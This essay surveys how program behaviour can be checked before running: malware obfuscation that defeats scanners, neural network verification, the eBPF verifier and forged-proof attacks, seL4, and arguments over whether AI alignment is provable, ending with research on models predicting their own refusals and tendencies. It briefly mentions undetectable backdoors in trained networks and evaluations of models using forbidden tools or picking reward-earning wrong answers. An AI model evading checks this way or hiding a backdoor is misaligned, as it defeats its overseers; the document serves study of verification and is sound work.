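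People easily forget that a program's behaviour can depend on the date. A program could behave well for months and then delete a folder on a date its author chose. Testing it before that date would show nothing unusual. Reading the code can work better than running it in this case, but only if the date appears in a recognisable form. The program could instead calculate the date or wait for a message. In a review of undecidability results about malware, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include detecting such trigger-based behaviour among the problems that no general method can solve.

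Much of what a program does also happens in code outside its file. Windows and Linux programs usually rely on shared libraries for tasks such as copying files. When a program starts, the operating system loads the libraries and fills in a table with the addresses of the routines the program needs. The program's instructions only jump to whatever address is in a given row of the table. The same file may therefore run different library code on two computers, or on one computer before and after an update.

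### Programs that resist reading

Malware authors deliberately make their programs harder to read. Cohen proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus, which he defined by its ability to copy itself into other programs. His proof uses a version of the contrary program that infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. He also proved that no procedure can always determine whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, which matters because a virus can rewrite itself each time it spreads.

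Cohen noted that these proofs don't rule out writing a detector for any particular virus, although for any given detector someone can write a virus that it misses. He therefore suggested looking for activity that is rare in normal use, and accepting that this would flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses. Oddly, his definition also counts a compiler that compiles a new version of itself as a virus. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly argues that the impossibility result is a reason to redefine the problem and aim for methods that work well in practice.

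Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested it against four commercial virus scanners, using three worms (programs that spread by themselves across networks). All four scanners recognised all three of the original worms. After obfuscation, two scanners missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. The scanners that still recognised some of the worms relied partly or wholly on the worms' data, which the obfuscation had not changed. When the researchers also changed the relevant bytes of data, those detections failed too.

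They also tried a more advanced research detector, which looked for a sequence of actions rather than a pattern of bytes. It searched for code that finds the program's own file and copies it elsewhere. It missed all three worms after they were obfuscated. Disassembly produced so many errors that the detector couldn't identify the calls to library routines. When the researchers switched off the part of the obfuscation that hid the jumps, the disassembly was correct, but the other parts still prevented the detector from identifying the calls or confirming that both used the same file name.

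This protection added modest overhead. The code of the altered Linux programs grew by 237% on average, and processor-heavy programs took about 50% longer to run. A stronger form of obfuscation sometimes made the code 30 times larger. The experiment used only three worms and the scanners of 2007, so it can't establish how often today's products fail. It does show that a detector can check for the right behaviour and still miss it because the disassembly before that check failed.

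Moser and colleagues recommended watching programs while they run, since most of these disguises stop working once the processor executes the real instructions. This reveals only the actions a program takes during the test, so it misses any that happen later. The simpler policy of refusing every program that looks obfuscated would also block legitimate software that some companies obfuscate to protect trade secrets.

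Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no general method can fully obfuscate every program. For some programs, every possible version of the code reveals something that running the program would not. A reader may still be unable to understand a particular obfuscated program, or to find the one fact she needs.

Appel (2002) concluded in *Deobfuscation is in NP* that recovering the original program from obfuscated code is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. This result also favours the reader. If she has the obfuscating tool, she can guess the original program, run the tool on her guess and compare the result with the code in front of her. Appel acknowledged that this doesn't immediately give a practical method. But it makes recovering the original program much easier than most exact questions about programs, many of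 which no algorithm can settle.

### Neural networks

A neural network presents almost none of these difficulties. The code that runs it is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Its instructions are easy to tell apart from its data, and they don't change. But its behaviour also depends on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which have no names or comments. A large language model has billions of them. Someone who reads the code can learn how the model combines its parameters, but not whether it will write a delete command.

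Many networks are built from units called ReLUs. Each one calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. A ReLU is therefore like a branch with two outcomes. A network with 300 of them could have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of outcomes, although many of these can never occur.

Questions about such a network are usually decidable, because it performs a fixed number of steps for each input and can't run forever, but they can be hard to answer. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NP. It is easy to check whether a given input makes a network break a rule, but finding such an input, or proving that none exists, may take extremely long. A method that did this quickly for every network could also be used to solve a vast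 range of other problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Logic puzzles can be turned into neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems made this way in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, using a technique inspired by Katz and colleagues. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, and each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. The network accepts an input only if it solves the puzzle, so proving that the network rejects every input also proves that the puzzle has no solution.

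In practice, verification has improved a lot. A standard test uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft. Early attempts to check whether a property held for these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of about two minutes each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47.

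The competition also includes much larger networks. The largest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and it was still the largest in 2026. The tools had to determine whether small changes to a picture could make the network label it wrongly. Some questions allowed only one pixel value to change, and others allowed all 150,528 to change. The 2026 problems also included image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, and two tools answered 20 of the 21 questions about them. But those questions were narrower, because the inputs were only five numbers, each restricted to a small range.

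Factors other than size also make a network hard to verify. The 2026 winner answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. But its developers' tool, given up to 1,000 seconds per question, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, even though the classifiers had been trained with methods intended to make them verifiable.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is especially hard to verify. The two image-recognising transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their proposers made them small enough to verify. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger. Some researchers have begun working on larger transformers, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper about verifying GPT models.

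The properties are also much simpler than the questions people ask about an agent. For an image classifier, researchers can express the question as a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, but nobody has found a similar way to express "will not delete anything the owner would miss". The competition's closest questions to language are about two networks with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user is asking whether she is talking to a machine. A larger language model turns her sentence into 30 numbers, which the small network classifies. The tools check that the small network gives the same answer throughout a range of numbers that covers several rewordings of a sentence. They don't check the larger model, so another rewording could produce numbers outside the range.

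Two further problems affect even a successful verification. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so a network very close to the limit may behave differently on a real machine. Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules in 2026 to deal with such cases. The tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked the required evidence.

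All of this assumes that the network's developer is not hiding anything. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even a test with access to all the parameters.

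## What can be checked before a program runs, and at what price?

A tool can establish a lot about many programs before they run. But Rice's theorem shows that no tool can take any program, always finish, and correctly decide whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property, such as "never deletes a protected file". A checker for such a property must therefore limit which programs it takes, sometimes fail to finish, reject some good programs or pass some bad ones.

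Some tools search for common mistakes and miss others, so a clean report proves little. A sound checker never passes a program that has the fault it looks for, but it usually rejects some good programs too. A checker that passes every good program is called complete. A tool can also avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to run forever on some programs. For example, it might run a program on a copy of the folder and wait to see whether the thesis disappears.

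Someone about to run an unfamiliar program should care most that the checker is sound, meaning that it never passes a bad program. She may lose the thesis if the checker wrongly passes a program, but only the use of the program if it wrongly rejects one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. It is harder to stay sound and still pass most of the good programs that people want to run.

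### Checking a loop with intervals

Writing outside an array is a common and dangerous fault, because it can overwrite unrelated data. Suppose that an array `a` has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and a program sets them all to zero:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

Interval analysis checks this loop without running it. It doesn't track the exact value of `i`, only the lowest and highest values that `i` could have at each point:

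1. When the program first reaches the test, `i` is 0, so its interval is [0, 0].
2. Inside the loop the interval is still [0, 0], so `a[i]` is within the array.
3. Adding 1 gives [1, 1]. The program then returns to the test, where `i` may now be 0 or 1, so the analysis widens the interval to [0, 1].
4. Each further round raises the upper end by one, until the interval at the test is [0, 10]. The test lets through only values below 10, so the interval inside the loop is [0, 9].
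5. Adding 1 gives [1, 10]. Combining this with the starting value gives [0, 10] again, so more rounds would change nothing and the analysis stops.

Inside the loop, `i` always lies between 0 and 9, so the program never writes outside the array. This procedure would be slow for a loop with a billion rounds, so practical tools often raise the upper bound on `i` to infinity after a few rounds and then use the test `i < 10` to lower it to 9.

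Now suppose that the programmer fills the array from the other end:

```
i = 0
j = 9
while i < 10:
    a[j] = 0
    i = i + 1
    j = j - 1
```

This program is also safe. It writes to entries 9, 8 and so on down to 0, and by the time `j` reaches −1, `i` is 10 and the loop has ended. But the analysis produces these intervals:

| Round | `i` at the test | `i` inside the loop | `j` inside the loop |
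|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [9, 9] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [8, 9] |
| 10 | [0, 9] | [0, 9] | [0, 9] |
| 11 | [0, 10] | [0, 9] | [−1, 9] |

In round 11, the test narrows the interval for `i` but not the one for `j`. The analysis can't rule out a write to `a[-1]`, so it rejects the program. The program is safe because `i` and `j` always add up to 9 inside the loop, but separate intervals can't express that, so they allow `i` to be 0 while `j` is −1.

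The programmer could get the checker to accept the loop by adding the test `if j >= 0` before the write. The test would never fail, but the program would run it before every write. Or the checker could track relations such as `i + j = 9`, but that takes longer and needs more code, which could contain mistakes.

### A restricted language: eBPF

Restricting what programs may do also makes them easier to check. Linux restricts eBPF programs, which users load into the kernel (the core of the operating system) for tasks such as filtering network traffic. Because code in the kernel can crash the computer or take it over, a component called the verifier checks each eBPF program before the kernel runs it.

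According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, a program may not read a register or a location in temporary memory before writing to it. It can access memory only through valid pointers (values that hold memory addresses) and only within set bounds. It can call only the kernel functions allowed for its type of program. The documentation also describes a first step that rejects all loops, but since 2019 the verifier has accepted loops that it can follow to the end.

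The verifier simulates the program's instructions along its possible paths. It tracks the range of each value, as in interval analysis, and any individual bits it knows. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier sets the number's minimum to 9 on the path where the test succeeds and its maximum to 8 on the path where it fails. It can accept both of the array loops above because it can follow them one iteration at a time with exact values.

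To reduce the number of paths it must check, the verifier skips the rest of a path when it reaches a situation covered by one it has already accepted. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* also gives fixed limits of 4,096 instructions for programs loaded by unprivileged users and 1 million instructions explored during the analysis. These limits ensure that the verifier always finishes, but a safe program that exceeds them can't run.

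The verifier also rejects safe programs when it fails to track how two values are related. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two records, one after the other, in 800 bytes of memory. The first record takes up between 0 and 800 bytes, and the second gets only the space that remains, so it can't extend past byte 800. But the verifier gives both the second record's starting point and its length the range [0, 800]. It adds the two, calculates that the record could end as late as byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

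Programmers lose time to rejections of this kind. A compiler may turn an accepted program into an equivalent one that the verifier rejects. The error message may not help much, because the verifier may stop far from the place where the program lost the information needed for the proof, as *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains. When a tool pointed to that place instead, an AI model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs in one attempt, up from 22.

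A program can pass the verifier and still not do what its author intended. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine types of bug in programs that the verifier accepts. The worst bug found in a real program leaked about four kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory with each file name the program reported. The verifier could confirm that the copied bytes fitted into their destination, but it couldn't determine where the file name ended.

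### Mistakes in the checker

The verifier is itself a large program, and a mistake in it can let an unsafe program pass. In 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in the verifier's handling of 32-bit ranges to gain full control of a Linux computer at the hacking contest Pwn2Own.

Researchers have since proved parts of the verifier's arithmetic correct. According to *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026), earlier work included machine-checked proofs of its rules for adding and subtracting numbers when only some of their bits are known. Linux 6.18 introduced a new multiplication method. But *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a report about a test version of Linux 6.19 in which a register's range failed the verifier's own consistency check. The warning means that the verifier's information about the program was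 inconsistent, though it doesn't show that an unsafe program got through.

Most eBPF faults are outside the verifier. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected faults from 2016 to 2025 and examined 642 of them in detail. The largest group involved what happens while programs are running, such as two activities using the same memory at the wrong moment. Faults were less common in the verifier and in the compiler that translates accepted programs into machine code. If that compiler mistranslates a program, the processor runs something different from what the verifier checked.

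### Proving one program correct: seL4

Developers can also write a program in an ordinary, unrestricted language and prove that this particular program is correct. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a computer-checked proof that its C code behaves as a formal specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (a readable form of machine code). The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 23 lines for each line of C. The team spent about 20 person-years on the proof and its tools, and about two on designing and writing the kernel.

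The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. In 2013, members of the group extended it to the machine code for one type of processor, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. This rules out the kind of attack Thompson described, in which a compiler secretly adds code that isn't in the source. But the proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it shows only that the kernel meets its specification, which may not cover everything users want.

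### Descriptions that the receiver can test or enforce

A user who receives a program usually can't prove anything about it herself. The program's author may be better able to, but she may have no reason to trust him. Three systems deal with this by having the author supply a description that her computer can test or enforce.

In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code. The receiver publishes a safety rule, and the author sends a program together with a formal proof that it follows the rule. The receiver's computer works out from the code what has to be proved, then checks each step of the attached proof. Finding a proof may be difficult, but checking it is routine. If somebody alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still shows that it follows the rule. The receiver doesn't have to trust the author, but does have to trust the rule, the hardware, and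 the software that works out what must be proved and checks the proof.

Recent projects apply this idea to eBPF. Suppose that the verifier can't confirm that the second record in the earlier example fits into the 800 bytes. It then writes down the condition under which the program would be unsafe. If s is the length of the first record, the condition is

0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and s + (800 − s) > 800.

The left side of the second inequality is always 800, so the condition would require 800 > 800, which is impossible. The real proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, most of which deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Cai and colleagues report that such proofs have allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it previously rejected. An ordinary program outside the kernel finds the proof, and the kernel only has to check it.

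The checker then has to be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker of one of these projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework. In some cases, the checker accepted the conclusion of a proof step without checking it. They showed that an attacker could forge proofs to get unsafe programs accepted. They then built a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the unsafe condition is impossible. Keel was also 1.3 times faster than the old checker. But users still have to trust the compiler, a few other components, and the verifier that produces the condition, because a proof about the wrong condition doesn't show that the program is safe.

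R. Sekar and colleagues proposed model-carrying code in 2003, partly because programmers rarely have full proofs of their programs. The programmer instead supplies a model of the program's security-related behaviour, such as which files it opens and which network connections it makes, and in what order. Software can produce the model by recording what the program does during tests. The user's computer compares the model with the user's policy before running the program. A monitor then watches the program and stops it if it does something outside the model.

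If the file cleaner's model lists only deletions of .tmp files, the monitor will block an attempt to delete the thesis, even if the author lied. The main drawback is that tests may miss rare but legitimate actions, and the monitor will then stop a program that is doing nothing wrong. The user has to trust the monitor, the operating system and the tool that compares the model with her policy, and her policy has to be right.

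The operating system OpenBSD has a simpler method called pledge. The developer adds a line to the program that names the types of operation it will still need, and the kernel kills the program if it tries anything else. The cleaner might contain this line:

```
pledge("stdio rpath cpath", NULL);
```

On OpenBSD, a program that cleans up temporary files can use the `pledge` call to limit itself to basic input and output, reading files, and creating or deleting them. If the cleaner later tried to contact a server, the kernel would kill it. A program can give up more permissions later, but it can't get old ones back. These permissions are broad, however. `cpath`, which allows creating and deleting files, covers a user's thesis as well as temporary files, so the developer also needs the `unveil` call to restrict the cleaner to certain folders.

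The user has to trust the kernel to enforce the pledge and the developer to include it. A malicious developer can leave it out, so pledge mainly limits the damage when an attacker takes over an honestly written program. It is still more reliable than the printed sentence "never touches documents", which has no effect on what the program can do.

### The claim that AI alignment is unverifiable

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend. Some researchers have argued from computability theory that nobody can verify this for advanced systems. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) asked whether a checker could tell if a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human would harm people. They proved that no checker can be right about every program. Their proof uses a program much like `trap`, except that it harms people instead of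 deleting the thesis.

To apply this to a superintelligent system, they assume that it can run any program on any input and can perform at least one harmful action. These assumptions don't make its safety unprovable. Suppose the cleaner lets users write file-selection rules in a full programming language. It can then run any program, and nobody can predict, for every possible rule, which files it will choose. But if each deletion must go through a fixed routine that spares protected files, one can still prove that the cleaner won't delete the thesis. The argument works only if the programs the system runs can trigger the harmful action.

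*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues from Gödel's theorem and the halting problem that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. Even if they do, the fixed routine would still protect the thesis.

A common reply to these arguments is that developers need a proof only for the system they choose to build, not a method for checking every possible AI system. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) prove that alignment is undecidable in general, but stress that this result concerns arbitrary systems ("The keyword here is arbitrary"). They suggest starting with components that have been proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. Developers could then build an unlimited number of provably safe systems,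 even though no method could sort all possible systems into safe and unsafe ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent system would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from their theorem. seL4 is written in C, a general language, and the proof covers that particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledged that people use smartphones every day without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen.

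The reply shows that a proof is possible in principle, not that anyone can produce one for an advanced AI system. seL4 is small, and its developers designed it with the proof in mind. Researchers have so far verified only neural networks that are much smaller than a large language model, and against much simpler requirements. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some safe programs may also have no safety proof within a given formal system. Developers could discard a design they can't prove safe and try another, but the designs they can prove safe might be much less capable.

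### Would it help if the system always stopped?

In an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues also proposed that AI systems should be guaranteed to stop. A typical neural network takes a fixed number of steps to produce an output, but an agent that calls a language model in a loop may run forever. They suggested adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

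If a system always stops and its input has L bits, someone could in principle run it on all 2^L possible inputs and check every output. This makes alignment decidable, but usually not practical to check. A message of only 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible values. Melo and colleagues say the number of steps should also be manageable, and give 2^80 as an example. At a billion steps a second, a single run of that length would take about 38 million years.

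Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having a "judge" program check each output while the system is in use and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The proposal relies mainly on this filter for safety, and the system needs to stop only so that the judge has an output to examine. As they acknowledge, stopping doesn't itself make a system safe. An agent that always stops within one second can still delete the thesis in that second.

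Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite, halting systems does not remove the difficulty. He accepts that exhaustive search can check a single fixed, finite system, although in the worst case this would take impossibly long. But he argues, from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, that no algorithm can determine, for every safety requirement, whether it holds in all possible finite systems. He thinks a general AI system needs this wider guarantee because it may rewrite itself into any of them.

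The objection holds for systems that are allowed to change themselves without restriction. No general method can determine in advance, for every such system, whether the next version will still be safe. But the objection is less convincing against Melo and colleagues' proposal, since developers can forbid changes that would remove the counter or the judge. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if a system can make only certain kinds of changes, though he says the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself.

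He also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. The cleaner that learns is a counterexample. Its rule for choosing files keeps changing, but a proof about its fixed protective routine stays valid. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that this cleaner isn't a general AI system, because he defines generality partly by unrestricted self-modification. The conflict between safety and generality would then come largely from his definition.

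Another of his theorems is that for any checker that looks at a limited set of inputs and accepts correct behaviour on them, there is a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but he wrongly extends the point to every checker that finishes in finite time. A checker can cover an unlimited number of inputs by reasoning about the code. Interval analysis did this for the first array loop, where it finished after a few rounds and proved something about every run without testing any.

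The same distinction affects his argument that an AI system powerful enough to supervise a general AI system would itself need a supervisor, and so on without end. A checker can be much simpler than the system whose work it checks. The eBPF proof checker has about 5,000 lines of code, and its check doesn't depend on how the program outside the kernel found the proof. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, the drawback is that an AI system that has to prove each action safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

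### Writing down what "safe" means

All of these arguments start from a precise definition of "safe" or "aligned". Alfonseca and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable set of control strategies written in a programming language. Melo and colleagues assume a judge that can classify every output, and they describe defining that judge as the main practical difficulty with their filter. The problem of defining safety is separate from the halting problem and would remain even if a perfect checker existed.

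Even a simple requirement can be difficult to write down. Suppose the owner asks for a proof that the cleaner never calls the delete command on thesis.doc. The cleaner could satisfy this and still overwrite the thesis with an empty file. She could require that the file's contents never change, but the cleaner could still move it to a folder where she would never find it. If she also forbids moving it, the cleaner could delete the only program on her computer that can open it. Each requirement is precise enough to prove, but none fully expresses what she wants, which is to be able to keep working on her thesis.

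eBPF avoids much of this difficulty because its verifier checks properties that programmers can define exactly, such as whether a program stays within its memory bounds. Even so, the program that leaked kernel memory with each file name passed every check. For an AI agent with access to someone's mailbox, the important requirements are harder to define. "Sends no email to addresses outside the company" is easy to enforce, but "sends nothing that would embarrass her" depends on the recipient, the history of the conversation and what she would think if she read the message.

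## How well do language models predict their own behaviour?

Language models don't predict their own behaviour very well, on the evidence so far. Without special training, a model's answers about its own tendencies are only loosely related to what it does, and they usually describe other models about as accurately. Training can teach a model to predict simple features of its own short answers, but this skill hasn't carried over to its behaviour in general. People will still be tempted to ask an agent what it will do, because nobody can prove that it will send nothing that would embarrass its user.

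### Why a model's answer isn't a dry run

A language model answers "What would you do with this folder?" by continuing the text that contains the question, without going through the real folder as the file cleaner's dry run does.

A language model can't run itself on a different input and look at the result unless someone gives it a tool for that. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, contrast this with a universal machine, which can run its own program. In their example, a user called Annie asks a model how it would reply to the message "Hi, my name is Eliza". The model may misunderstand and ask Annie whether she wants to change her name, or it may understand the question but predict a greeting that it wouldn't produce.

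The length of the reply also matters. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and does a fixed amount of calculation for each. It could in principle work out a one-word reply internally and then answer a question about it. But each word of a story depends on the words before it, so the model would have to write the story to find out how it goes. It could write a draft in its chain of thought, but the draft might still differ from the story it would write if a user asked for one.

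Chance also complicates tests of self-prediction, because models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. Researchers therefore either set the temperature to zero or run the model many times and compare the predicted rate of a behaviour with the measured rate.

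The user can approximate a dry run by giving the model the real prompt in a separate session and reading the reply. This is easy for a question in a chat window. To test an agent with access to her files, she would need a realistic copy of the folder, and a long task may be expensive to repeat. An accurate self-prediction would be most useful in those cases.

### Models trained to predict their own answers

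The best-known evidence that models can predict themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), in which models were asked how they would reply to hypothetical prompts. The conference version (2025) gives the example of a list of countries: Laos, Peru, Fiji. The model has to predict the second character of the country it would add. In a separate session, it receives the list and adds a country. If it adds Togo, the right prediction was "o". The questions always concern a property of the reply, because a model asked for the whole reply could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the prompt.

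The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on six sets of tasks it hadn't trained on. It had to predict the same properties in testing as in training. The models couldn't use a chain of thought. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

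Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has special access to itself, since it could have picked up patterns from the 30,000 examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour:

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
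| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. But the weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

In a further experiment, researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training contained no questions about the model's own behaviour, but it changed the model's answers to many prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. So the model wasn't simply repeating facts about itself that it had memorised during the first round of training.

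The successes were limited to short replies. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. The researchers suspect that a model predicts a property of its reply by working out the reply internally and then extracting the property, which would explain why it fails on long replies.

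Binder and colleagues also tested a more practical question, whether a model will change its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", and found that a model had no advantage in predicting itself. Llama's predictions about itself were 74.5% accurate, while those of GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, were 76.5% accurate. Training in self-prediction also did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge, such as the ability to coordinate with copies of the same model. The researchers acknowledge that self-prediction has no practical use yet, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a short prompt can just run it.

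### Self-knowledge or similarity?

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models come from different companies and have different training data, not because Llama has private access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it should have some advantage in predicting itself even without introspection. To allow for this, they tested whether a model's answers fit itself better than they fit a nearly identical model.

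Their test uses pairs of sentences, usually one grammatical and one not. For sentences S₁ and S₂, the researchers calculated a model's direct preference from the probabilities it assigns to them:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities of the possible answers. For each pair of models A and B, they measured how closely A's stated preferences followed B's direct preferences. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

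The models usually picked the right sentence by either method, but the two methods often disagreed about which items they got right. Agreement was about 0.25, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. More importantly, a model's stated preferences matched a closely related model's direct preferences about as well as they matched its own. The match was better when the models were more similar, and Song and colleagues found no further improvement when a model was compared with itself. A second experiment, in which models had to choose the likelier next word, gave no evidence of special access either.

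This doesn't refute Binder's result, because the models in the grammar study had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. But the objection does point to a comparison missing from Binder's main experiment, in which nobody trained a near twin of Llama on Llama's record to see whether it could match Llama's 48.5%. The experiment with changed behaviour comes closer because it compares two versions of GPT-4o, but it covers only prompts where their answers differed.

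The dispute matters less to someone who only wants an accurate forecast. If a model predicts its own behaviour correctly because it is predicting a system that works the way it does, the prediction is still correct. But a very similar model could then predict that behaviour equally well, so the user would have no special reason to ask the model they are about to use.

Under the definition that Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model without this advantage to a man who is shown a thermometer reading taken while he slept. He can correctly report that he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

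One study tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could report their own temperature setting. Each model wrote a sentence, then judged whether the setting was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and when it asked for a factual one, they nearly always answered "low", whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models judged their own setting no more accurately than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance. The answers seem to reflect general knowledge about what high-temperature text looks like.

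A different kind of experiment gives more support for introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test of whether Claude models could detect changes to their internal activity. To produce a pattern for "all capitals", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity on a text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activity in another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before the pattern had affected any text from which they could have inferred it.

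This shows that a model's report can sometimes depend directly on its internal state. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that models usually fail. The experiment also concerns the model's state at the time of the question, whereas an agent that will tidy a folder tomorrow may have no internal state today that represents which files it will delete.

### Refusals, word lists and hard questions

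Ezra and colleagues tested 15 models on three kinds of self-prediction, without training them for it. They put the accuracy of random guessing at 50% in each test.

In the association test, a model lists five words it associates with a target word. In another session, it is asked which of several words were on that list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 63%. Most models said that far too many of the words were on their lists. Since most of the words offered weren't on the lists, a program that always answered "not on the list" would have scored above 50%, so 63% may not be a good score.

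The difficulty test gives a model four exam questions with their answers. The model must rank them by how hard it will find them. Questions it gets wrong count as hardest, and the number of tokens it needs breaks ties. The score is the proportion of pairs it puts in the right order. Larger models scored around 70%, with GPT-4.1 reaching 73%, and smaller ones scored around 60%. Models that write out their reasoning averaged 68.3%, and comparable models that don't averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models were clearly better at answering the questions.

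The refusal test is the most relevant to safety. A model predicts whether it will answer a request, receives the request in a separate session, and then judges whether its reply answered it. The requests included about 1,000 harmless and harmful questions. Models did better on average here than in the other tests, and o4-mini again came first. Ezra and colleagues report that it averaged 73% across all three tests, with 63% and 67% in the other two, so its refusal score must have been nearly 90%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one of the best records on ordinary benchmarks, scored only 32%. When models were wrong, they had mostly predicted a refusal and then answered the request, so a user who relied on the prediction would have expected more caution than the model showed.

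The researchers also asked each model to write a question it would probably get wrong. Llama 3.2 produced "What is the capital of France?", with the explanation that it might choose Berlin. It answered correctly when asked, and nearly all the other models also produced questions they could answer.

The tests used models from 2025 with default settings and no search for better prompts. They also counted an answer in the wrong format as an error, which lowered the scores of models that follow instructions poorly.

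### Predicting tendencies

People considering an agent usually want to know about its tendencies, such as how often it gives in to pressure or breaks a rule, more than about the second letter of its next reply. The largest study of such predictions is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. It covers nine evaluations:

- bias in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan
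- use of a forbidden tool under growing pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing a wrong exam answer that earns more points
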